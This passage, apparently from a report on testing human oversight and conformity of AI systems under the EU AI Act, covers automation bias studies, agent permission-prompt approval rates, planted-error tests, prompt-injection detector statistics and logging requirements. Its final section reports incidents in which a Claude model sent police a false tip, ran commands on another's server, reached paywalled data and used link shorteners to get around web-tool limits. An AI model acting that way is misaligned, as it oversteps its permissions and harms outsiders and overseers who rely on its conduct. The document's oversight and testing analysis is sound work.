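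Training is the usual remedy, and the easiest to document. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. The half given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while the half given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

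The average understates the damage because it includes the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. But the trial shows that a training certificate, which would satisfy a checklist, is weak evidence that its holder will catch errors.

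*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working quickly. Studies with experts on realistic tasks found a much weaker effect or none, and the survey suggests that a lack of incentives explains much of the difference. The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan don't fit this explanation well, since they were experts doing medical work, though no real patient depended on their answers. Because the results vary this much, a company can't infer from published studies how its own staff will behave.

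The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An assessor should therefore compare the steps needed to accept an AI output with the steps needed to reject it. If accepting a loan score takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, the software encourages overseers to let errors through.

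Better design can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of them with serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings work only if the other models recognise the error. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light may be green, and a doctor who has learned to rely on it could become less careful than before.

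### Dangerous requests from agents

People who approve an agent's actions face a similar task, but with many more decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

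Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught just six that it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to only 89.6%. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and the code wasn't their own, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier. A bigger problem is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity.

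Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven overreached, such as reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. If we treat these averages as one reviewer's results, the false-alarm rate is 5.9% and d' is roughly 1.8.

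However, the hit rate depends on what counts as an error. Of these 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have wanted the call, so an assessor who plants errors should choose ones that nobody could reasonably want.

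Another group in the study wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They mostly chose "ask", and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the software asked them about. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18 but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Participants in every group said they felt in control, so an assessor will learn little about how many errors overseers catch by asking them whether they feel in control.

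### What approval rates reveal about attention

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on AI security. Many users also stop reviewing individual actions as they gain experience. New users use fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber.

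These figures suggest inattention, but they can't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 8 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 98.2% |
| Rejects 18 requests at random | Usually none | Usually 18 of 990 | 98.2% |

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if one provides real protection and the other almost none. The approval rate does put an upper limit on the share of harmful requests a reviewer could have caught. If 10% of requests are harmful and the reviewer approves 97% of all requests, at least 7 in every 10 harmful ones get through. To calculate this limit, the assessor has to know how many requests are harmful, which usually means planting them.

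The rate also leaves out actions that nobody reviewed. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and the 97% doesn't include them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt gave too little information, such as by showing only a short command that ran a long script.

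Comparing approval rates across situations is more informative than looking at a single rate. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it when they have something substantial to read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between reviewing code and approving actions in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

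Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, and heavy users may hear about more incidents, though the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The result is still a problem for Article 14, which relies on overseers remaining "aware" of automation bias. However, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

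Changes over time are easy to misinterpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews in which 400 people repeatedly judged code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's work, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period.

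Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. However, better code would also give an equally attentive reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But a team may also learn to give its agent better instructions, and the code would then improve as the reviewers gained experience.

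Time stamps can also mislead. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes waited longer in a queue. The time between opening a request and approving it would be a better measure, since someone who approves a forty-line command after half a second can't have read it.

Software that learns from past approvals can make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that stops asking after ten approvals in a row could grant permanent permission on the basis of ten careless clicks.

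### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

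*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that companies often introduce an AI system because they expect it to decide better than people do, and then assign those same people to find its mistakes. The paper finds inconsistent evidence for remedies such as training and confidence scores, but cites cases in which human operators did catch a system's errors. It concludes that the law needs a clearer concept of effective oversight.

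Others think the job can be made easier. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that people who make the final decision may rely on AI too much or lose their skills, and looks for interfaces that would support them better. The doctors who saw the traffic light are evidence for this view. The decline among Anthropic's testers is a plausible reason to limit workloads, and Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. These studies suggest that overseers' performance isn't fixed, though none shows that such measures work in every setting.

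The disagreement is partly about facts, which a test can settle for a particular workplace. The EU's own data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only if human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Green similarly demands evidence before use. His worry about legitimacy is harder to answer, because even if officers catch 95% of a scoring model's errors, the bank might still have no good reason to use the model. A test can at least stop a company from citing oversight as a safeguard when its overseers have failed the test.

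### What the standards offer

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18229-3 has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", and others on awareness of automation bias and on "Overload and conflict". The testing clause fits on one page with the awareness clause and the start of the clause on interpreting outputs, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed procedure.

A draft of ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, appeared in November 2025 and was open for comment until 16 February 2026 (DIN, *Information technology*, 2025). Guidance can help a company design its oversight, but an assessor needs requirements with pass marks, which the company will probably have to set itself.

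AESIA comes closest to a practical test by recommending a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose that the doctor has to notice and correct. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and for training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error.

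This rule is right for insulin, but people in a test environment know they are being tested. Where software can reliably stop a planted case before it has any effect, testing during normal work gives a more realistic result. Anthropic's study had a similar safeguard, in that approving the dangerous text never ran a dangerous command.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose a bank has 20 loan officers who each review 60 recommendations a day, or 24,000 in four weeks. The test could run as follows:

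1. The assessor chooses types of error from the bank's risk analysis. Two experienced officers who won't take part confirm that each planted recommendation is wrong, and that the file on the screen contains enough information to show it.
2. The bank and the assessor fix the pass marks.
3. Over four weeks, the assessor adds 480 invented applications to the normal queue, 240 with a wrong recommendation and 240 similar ones with a right recommendation. The software blocks every resulting loan, letter and credit record.
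4. The officers know that the bank runs such tests, but not when or with which cases.
5. The assessor records whether the officer rejects each recommendation, what decision replaces it, how long the review takes and at what time of day it happens.
6. Other officers decide a sample of the same applications without seeing a recommendation.

The last step distinguishes automation bias from a lack of knowledge. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure of the bias, counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then accepts a wrong output. Asking officers for a first judgement on every application would change the way they work, so it is more practical here to compare them with a group that decides without the model. If 90% of officers decide correctly without the model and 63% with it, the model is misleading them. If both groups score 63%, the officers probably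 don't know the rule.

The pass mark should depend on how much harm the bank can accept. If 1% of the model's recommendations are wrong, there are 240 errors in four weeks, and officers who catch 80% of them let 48 through. A bank that can accept only 12 needs officers who catch 95%. Few of the experiments above give any reason to expect a rate that high, so the bank would do better to improve the model or add an automatic check.

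With a pass mark of 80%, the results might look like this:

| Measurement | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All planted errors rejected | At least 80% | 197 of 240 (82%) |
| Misread income | At least 70% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Applicant confused with someone else | At least 70% | 71 of 80 (89%) |
| Outdated lending rule | At least 70% | 50 of 80 (63%) |
| Errors in the last two hours of the day | At least 70% | 35 of 60 (58%) |
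| Right recommendations rejected | At most 10% | 19 of 240 (8%) |

The bank fails the test even though its overall hit rate is high enough, because its officers often miss recommendations that use the outdated rule and catch only 58% of errors in the last two hours of the day, compared with 90% earlier. The bank could show the current rule next to each recommendation, and either reduce the daily load to 45 cases or give officers other work in the late afternoon. The assessor should also check the replacement decisions, because an officer who spots a misread income but then approves too large a loan has not fully corrected the error. Twelve planted errors per officer are too few to judge individuals, and whether the total of 240 is enough to judge the bank depends on how certain the assessor needs to be.

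The bank shouldn't use the results to punish individual officers. An officer who fears a reprimand for each miss can protect themselves by rejecting more, and the limit on false alarms would expose this only after it had harmed customers.

A pass applies only to the conditions of the test. If the officers passed at 45 cases a day, the bank can't rely on that result after raising the load to 60. It should also repeat the test after any change to the model or the review screen, after replacing a large share of the officers, after a serious error gets through in live use, and otherwise once a year. Between tests, it makes sense to keep planting a few cases each week, because officers who know the test is over will expect fewer errors and may gradually go back to accepting everything.

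## From test results to a finding of conformity

A test of loan officers might show that they rejected 82% of planted errors and 8% of correct recommendations. An assessor then has to decide whether those figures, together with the bank's policies, settings and past records, are enough to conclude that the bank meets the requirement. The assessor should write down the rule for this decision before seeing any results, including what to do when pieces of evidence conflict. The possible verdicts should include "not tested". Otherwise, a requirement that nobody had time to check can easily appear in the audit report as met.

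### Five kinds of evidence

The table shows how the requirement "security teams are alerted to attempted attacks" applies to the online shop's refund agent. It lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the shop provides | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A signed document that calls for alerts within two minutes | Management wants alerts | Nobody has built them |
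| Configuration | An active alert rule with the security team's address | The software should send alerts | The address belongs to someone who has left |
| Sampled records | 25 past alerts with times and analysts' notes | These alerts arrived and someone dealt with them | Other attacks produced no alert |
| Live test | Planted attacks, traced as far as the analyst | The whole path worked for these attacks in those weeks | A later update has broken it |
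| Continuous measurement | A year of results from attacks planted every week | The path kept working as staff and software changed | The planted attacks are all of familiar types |

Evidence too weak to confirm a claim can still refute it. If the configuration shows that someone has switched the alert off, the shop fails and the assessor can skip the live test. If the configuration looks fine, the shop might pass, but the assessor still needs to run the live test.

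The assessor, not the shop, should choose the sample of records. The alert queue omits any attack that failed to produce an alert, so it is better to pick 25 blocked prompts from the filter's log and look for the alert that each should have caused. Aona, which sells software for controlling employees' use of AI, says a common mistake is to assume that a blocked action proves an alert reached the security team.

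The policy is still worth reading. An organization might pass a live test because one conscientious analyst watches the queue at night while off duty, and would fail the same test after that analyst left.

The shop has to keep planting attacks to measure continuously, because counting alerts is not enough. All this evidence concerns the refund agent. If the purchasing agent's alerts reach no one, the shop as a whole doesn't meet the requirement, however good the refund agent's results are.

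### What 59 detections in 59 trials support

Suppose the shop claims that its detector catches at least 95% of attacks. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching 59 attacks out of 59 would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. If the true rate were lower, the chance would be smaller. An assessor who sees 59 detections in 59 independent trials can therefore report a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. With 58 detections in 58 trials, the chance is 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

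The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate f after n trials without a failure:

(1 - f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3.0. For 59 trials, 3/n gives 5.1%, and the exact bound is just under 5%. "95% confidence" means that a detector below the required rate would pass this procedure at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

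A rule that allows no misses is hard on good detectors. One with a true rate of 99% would fail it almost half the time. The assessor can allow a few misses in exchange for more trials and still support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The assessor has to choose a row before starting. If the shop may repeat the 59-trial test until it gets a clean run, a detector with a true rate of 95% has a 39% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every run, including abandoned ones. Testing many requirements causes a similar problem. If 40 controls all perform exactly at the limit, two of them will on average pass by luck.

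Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent may resist an attack in one run and fall for the same text in the next. Running each test case only once, as is normal for conventional software, can therefore mislead. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, describes the resulting uncertainty, in which the test suite passes and coverage looks good but it is unclear what the tests have validated.

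Repeating each test helps, but it does not replace testing different attacks. Suppose an assessor runs six attacks ten times each and the detector catches all 60 attempts. If the detector's response depends mostly on the wording, the assessor has tested only six attacks, and six successes rule out only a miss rate above 39%, even though 60 out of 60 looks slightly better than 59 out of 59. Running 59 different attacks once each gives a better estimate of the overall rate. The assessor can then repeat some of them to measure how much the result varies for the same text.

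The variation matters because attackers can repeat an attack. An attack that the detector catches 95% of the time has about an even chance of going undetected at least once in 14 independent attempts. Whether the attacker gets 14 attempts depends on how the shop responds to the first alert.

### When the trials do not resemble the attacks

The calculation assumes that the 59 trials are a random sample of the attacks the shop will face. They almost never are, because the assessor usually takes them from public collections or writes them. Suppose 70% of real attacks resemble the test cases, and the detector catches 97% of them. The other 30% are in languages the assessor didn't test, and the detector catches 40% of those. The real detection rate is then about 80%, but the detector could still catch all 59 test attacks. More trials of the same kind would make the assessor more confident in a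 figure that doesn't apply to the attacks the shop will face.

An assessor can reduce this error by including more types of attack and reporting a result for each. Adaptive attackers are a harder problem because they don't choose attacks at random. Once they notice that messages in one language get through, they send all their messages in that language. The relevant detection rate is then 40%, or lower if they keep improving the wording. No number of fixed test cases can establish a lower bound on that rate. The assessor can hire testers who see the detector's responses and have, say, two weeks to get past it. If they fail, that is evidence about what those testers can do in that time, but it can't be converted into a detection rate for all attackers.

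A finding should therefore state what the assessor sampled from. Another assessor can check "detects at least 95% of attacks generated from list 3, tested in October against model version 7", but not "detects 95% of attacks".

### Changes that call for a retest

The October result applies to the system as it was in October. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from an industry association for cloud security, calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and further ones after significant changes. Auditors should ask how the company maintains assurance when a provider updates or retrains a model. The guidelines leave it to the company to decide which changes are significant, so a contract should list them:

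| Change | What to test again first |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces or retrains the model | Planted attacks and harmless look-alikes |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Planted attacks, and actions that should need approval |
| The agent gets a new tool | The approval gate, the completeness of the log and the stop |
| Someone changes a filter or threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates together |
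| Analysts leave, or each gets more alerts | Time to response, in unannounced drills |
| Attackers start using a new technique | Attacks of that type, even if the system hasn't changed |

A customer of a hosted model may not learn of an update unless the log records the exact model identifier. If it does, a new identifier can trigger the retest automatically. Staff changes are easier to overlook because they leave no trace in the software. If half the analysts leave, the detector's rate stays the same, but the share of attacks the company stops may fall sharply.

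The list in the contract should go further than the AI Act, which requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. A prompt edit that the provider planned for could make an attack easier without counting as a substantial modification.

A company that edits its prompt every week can't run a two-week test each time. It could run an automated set of attacks after every change and the full test, with analysts, once or twice a year. The automated set needs new attacks regularly, or the developers will gradually adjust the system to pass the old ones. OWASP's *AI security testing* ends its general procedure with a retest after fixes. The assessor should use new attacks of the same type in this retest, because the developers may have blocked only the exact wording that got through before.

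### Who assesses, and how

Several organisations publish procedures for checking AI systems. They differ most in whether the assessor operates a control or only reads about it.

| Procedure | Who assesses | Evidence accepted | Exercised or inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS research wiki | Developers, penetration testers, auditors or prospective customers | Whatever the wiki lists for the requirement, such as settings or test results | Either, depending on the requirement |
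| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Developers, testers or auditors | The system's responses to test cases | Exercised |
| AICM auditing guidelines | Internal or external auditors | Interviews, documents, settings and logs | Mostly inspected |
| HITRUST | For certification, an external firm that HITRUST has authorised | Policies, procedures, samples and measurements | Mostly inspected, with sample-based tests where possible |
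| ISO/IEC 42001 | For certification, an outside certification body | Documents, interviews and records | Mostly inspected |

The wiki lists its audit steps in a column headed "Verification Approach". OWASP suggests using AISVS for design, development, audits, penetration tests and procurement, so a buyer told that a system has been "verified" against AISVS should ask whether the claim comes from an outside tester or the system's developer.

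OWASP (2025) also publishes the AI Testing Guide, first released in November 2025, which contains repeatable test cases for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. According to HackerNoob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, the tester defines an objective, runs the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy. This is the most hands-on of the procedures, but it hardly covers monitoring. None of the 32 test cases in OWASP's repository has logging or alerting in its title. The closest are those on the limits of agents' behaviour and on over-reliance on AI. A tester who follows the guide may find that a prompt injection works but never check whether the security team received an alert.

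The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) covers alerting in more detail. Under its control LOG-03, the auditor interviews the people responsible and then checks the written procedures, the monitoring, the captured events, the alert settings and the recipients. The auditor must also verify that alerts go out when an event crosses a threshold, but the control doesn't require a test attack, so reading old notifications could be enough. Control LOG-05 adds evidence that people reviewed the anomalies and took timely action, which the March draft of AISVS lacked. The AICM package also includes a 320-question questionnaire and a mapping to the AI Act, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells companies to verify that their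 assessors are qualified and independent.

HITRUST's procedure resembles the ladder of evidence above. For the monthly check of inputs and outputs, the assessor looks at five things: policy, procedure, implementation, measurement and management of the problems found. But the example of an implementation test repeats the requirement almost word for word, so the assessor has to work out how to test it. For measurement, the assessor determines what percentage of the requirement's elements the company's measures address. A company with one measure for inputs and one for outputs would score 100% even if both showed that its filters were failing. That failure should come up under management, where the assessor checks how often the company dealt with the issues it found.

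ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on event logs. The company must decide in which phases of the system's life to keep them, and must at least keep them while the system is in use. The auditor can check that the company made this decision, wrote it down and followed it. But the auditor can accept the log without testing whether anyone could use it to reconstruct a wrong refund.

The conformity assessment for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is in a separate document, TS 104 216. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development, so it was not yet settled who may assess, what evidence they may accept and whether they must operate the controls. Until ETSI publishes TS 104 216, a company that claims to meet EN 304 223 should name the assessor and describe the assessment method.

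### Self-assessment and third-party assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act has two routes for assessing the conformity of systems listed in Annex III. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that the design process and post-market monitoring match the documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, reviews the quality management system and the documentation. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

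For most Annex III uses, including credit and employment, the Act prescribes internal control, so the bank's loan-scoring model can reach the market without any outsider testing the override. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full, and otherwise need a notified body. While the logging and oversight standards remain drafts, that option is hardly available in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that member states had formally designated no notified bodies under the Act as of early 2026, and that all AI in the products covered by Annex I will need third-party assessment.

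On either route, the provider prepares the technical documentation and issues an EU declaration of conformity. It also has to register most Annex III systems in an EU database. An authority can later ask for the evidence and reach a different conclusion.

Self-assessment has advantages. The provider knows the system best and can test it every week, and requiring an outside assessor for every hiring tool would create a long queue. But the provider also chooses the attacks, the pass mark and the number of attempts, so it could produce the clean run in ten attempts described earlier without falsifying anything. Providers could make their results much more believable by depositing the test plan with an outside party before the test and keeping records of every run. These steps are still needed when a notified body is involved if it mainly reads documents the provider has written.

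### Turning legal duties into checks

An assessor has to work out what a legal duty means in practice. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that developers may struggle to do this. The most detailed attempt to help them is *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025). It groups the duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings, divides these into 48 smaller requirements, and assigns 66 verification activities to them. For details that the law leaves open, it draws on standards, an auditing manual and research papers.

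Each activity is either a control, which concerns processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven activities under human oversight are controls, as are the two on keeping operational logs. One of the seven is to confirm that an operator can take over at any time during operation, and an assessor could reasonably conclude from the control label that reading the override procedure is enough. Some of the tests are also indirect. One requires the assessor to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", which a report from the provider would show.

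Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software that the vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside its vehicles. Some entries record work already done, such as tests with synthetic attacks and simulated heavy traffic. Others are instructions for future work, such as "ensure the IDS [intrusion detection system] has a fallback mode". The case therefore illustrates how to organise an assessment, but it doesn't conclude whether the software conforms. It also sets no pass thresholds, so the engineers would know to report a detection rate but not how high it must be.

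The mapping is still a useful start because it lets a provider quickly see which duties have no evidence yet. A provider who copies it should check the references, though, because it lists the duty to keep automatically generated logs under Article 18, while the final Act has it in Article 19.

### Two logs that pass the same audit

Suppose two online shops use the same kind of refund agent. One keeps the seven linked records described earlier, including the version of the refund policy, and anchors them with an outside auditor. The other writes the time, the customer and the amount to a text file that any administrator can edit. Both have a logging policy, a person responsible for it and a yearly review, so both could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of their event logs. But only the first could find out from its records that its agent had followed an outdated refund policy.

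Critics of flexible standards have a strong case here, because customers who see the same certificate will assume that the logs are similar. Buscemi and colleagues describe materially different ways of verifying the same duty, which may arise across organisations, sectors and member states, as a central risk of the AI Act. When this happens, a careful provider spends more than a careless one for the same result.

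There are also good reasons for flexibility. A single list of fields would be partly meaningless for both a loan-scoring model, which doesn't retrieve policy documents, and an insulin pump, which doesn't issue refunds. Aviation authorities can prescribe what a flight recorder must record because airliners are much more alike than AI systems are. Lists also go out of date, and one from 2022 would probably have left out tool calls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* describes its audit steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive", and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* gives the pace of change in generative AI as a reason for auditors to use professional judgement.

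These reasons support letting a company decide how to build its log, but they are much weaker reasons for letting it decide what the log must achieve. A standard could leave the fields open but require that an outsider, using only the log, can answer a set of questions about any action with consequences: who requested it, which rule allowed it, what information the system used and what happened as a result. The assessor would pick actions at random and try to answer the questions for each one. The shop with the text file would fail because its log doesn't show which rule allowed an action.

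Such a standard costs more to assess, and part of the dispute shifts to which questions to include. Some details are also better fixed outright, such as synchronised clocks, a minimum retention period and protection against alteration, because they make sense for nearly every high-risk system and an assessor can check them quickly. For the rest, a company that wants flexibility should have to show that its own design answers the questions. Those specific to its system should come from the provider's risk analysis.

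## What the requirements miss when agents act with little human involvement

A log can contain the answers to all these questions and still go unread for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public web form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was in an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September.

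The tip is one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, reached data the owner had put behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not cover these evaluations and internal uses, but an agent under test on the live internet can affect outsiders just as a deployed one can.

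### Eighty-one days from the tip to the police

Anthropic and the police both had a record of the tip. Anthropic's transcript included the instructions and the text that the model entered. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police had the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam, but did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

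| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which it found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts |
| August | Anthropic finds a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts |
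| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The police say they learned of the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Counting to 7 October, Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice anything and the other nine to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

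The order of Anthropic's search explains part of it. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, the company began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then moved on to tests with deliberate internet access, and only later to less serious contact with real websites. This is a sensible way to find the worst incidents first, but it left form submissions until late.

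The January break-in took about seven months to find. A company that deleted its logs at the AI Act's six-month minimum would probably have had no logs of it left to search by August.

### Requirements that would have shortened the delay

*C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, the April draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, has several requirements relevant to the tip. Their numbers and levels may differ in version 1.0.

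| Draft number | Level | What it requires | Likely effect on the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2.1 | 1 | Human approval for actions such as external notifications | Holds the tip, if the software counts a web form as a notification |
| 9.3.1 | 1 | A sandbox for each tool, with only the network access it needs | Blocks the tip, if the tool may read webpages but not submit data |
| 9.7.1 | 1 | A check of each action against fixed rules before it runs | Blocks the tip, if someone has written a rule on forms |
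| 9.7.3 | 2 | A check for unintended side effects afterwards | Reveals the tip, as soon as someone reads the result |
| 9.4.3 | 2 | Tamper-evident logs | None |

The "if" in the third row matters most. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general, so a gate that enforced exactly these rules would probably have let the tip through.

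A check for side effects doesn't require anyone to foresee a police form. The software only has to flag every run that sent data to an outside website. If a company makes 20,000 test runs a day and 1% of them do this, someone has 200 runs to look at, or a little over three hours' work at one minute each. But 9.7.3 sets no time limit, so a company could run the check once a quarter and still comply. A testable version might read:

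> Verify that, whenever an agent sends data to a website not on its approved list, a named person receives the run's transcript within one hour and records a decision within 24 hours. The requirement applies to agents in testing and in live use.

With this rule, Anthropic could have known about the tip by 20 July. An incident-reporting deadline would have helped much less, because such deadlines usually start when the company learns of the incident. Here it could have shortened only the last nine days.

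Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its own tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company already knew the cases when it built the tools. An assessor would want to test the tools on new cases of the same kinds. Conrad Stosz of the oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, said the disclosure underscored the need for independent verification.

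### Tracing an action through three agents

The police could not have traced the tip themselves, because nothing in their record linked it to an AI company. The April draft requires every agent to have its own cryptographic identity and to authenticate to the systems it uses (9.4.1, Level 1). A public tip form doesn't require such an identity, and there are good reasons to accept anonymous tips.

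Tracing should be easier between companies that do business with each other. Suppose a warehouse manager at the online shop asks an assistant agent to order 500 medium boxes. The assistant passes the job to the shop's purchasing agent, which orders from a sales agent at the packaging supplier. The supplier's agent charges the shop's account 800 euros. Large boxes arrive, and the shop wants to know who ordered them.

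This is a delegation chain, the sequence by which authority passes from a person to an agent and from that agent to others. Four records are enough to trace the order if they contain the following:

| Record and its writer | Who acts, and for whom | Link | Permission and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
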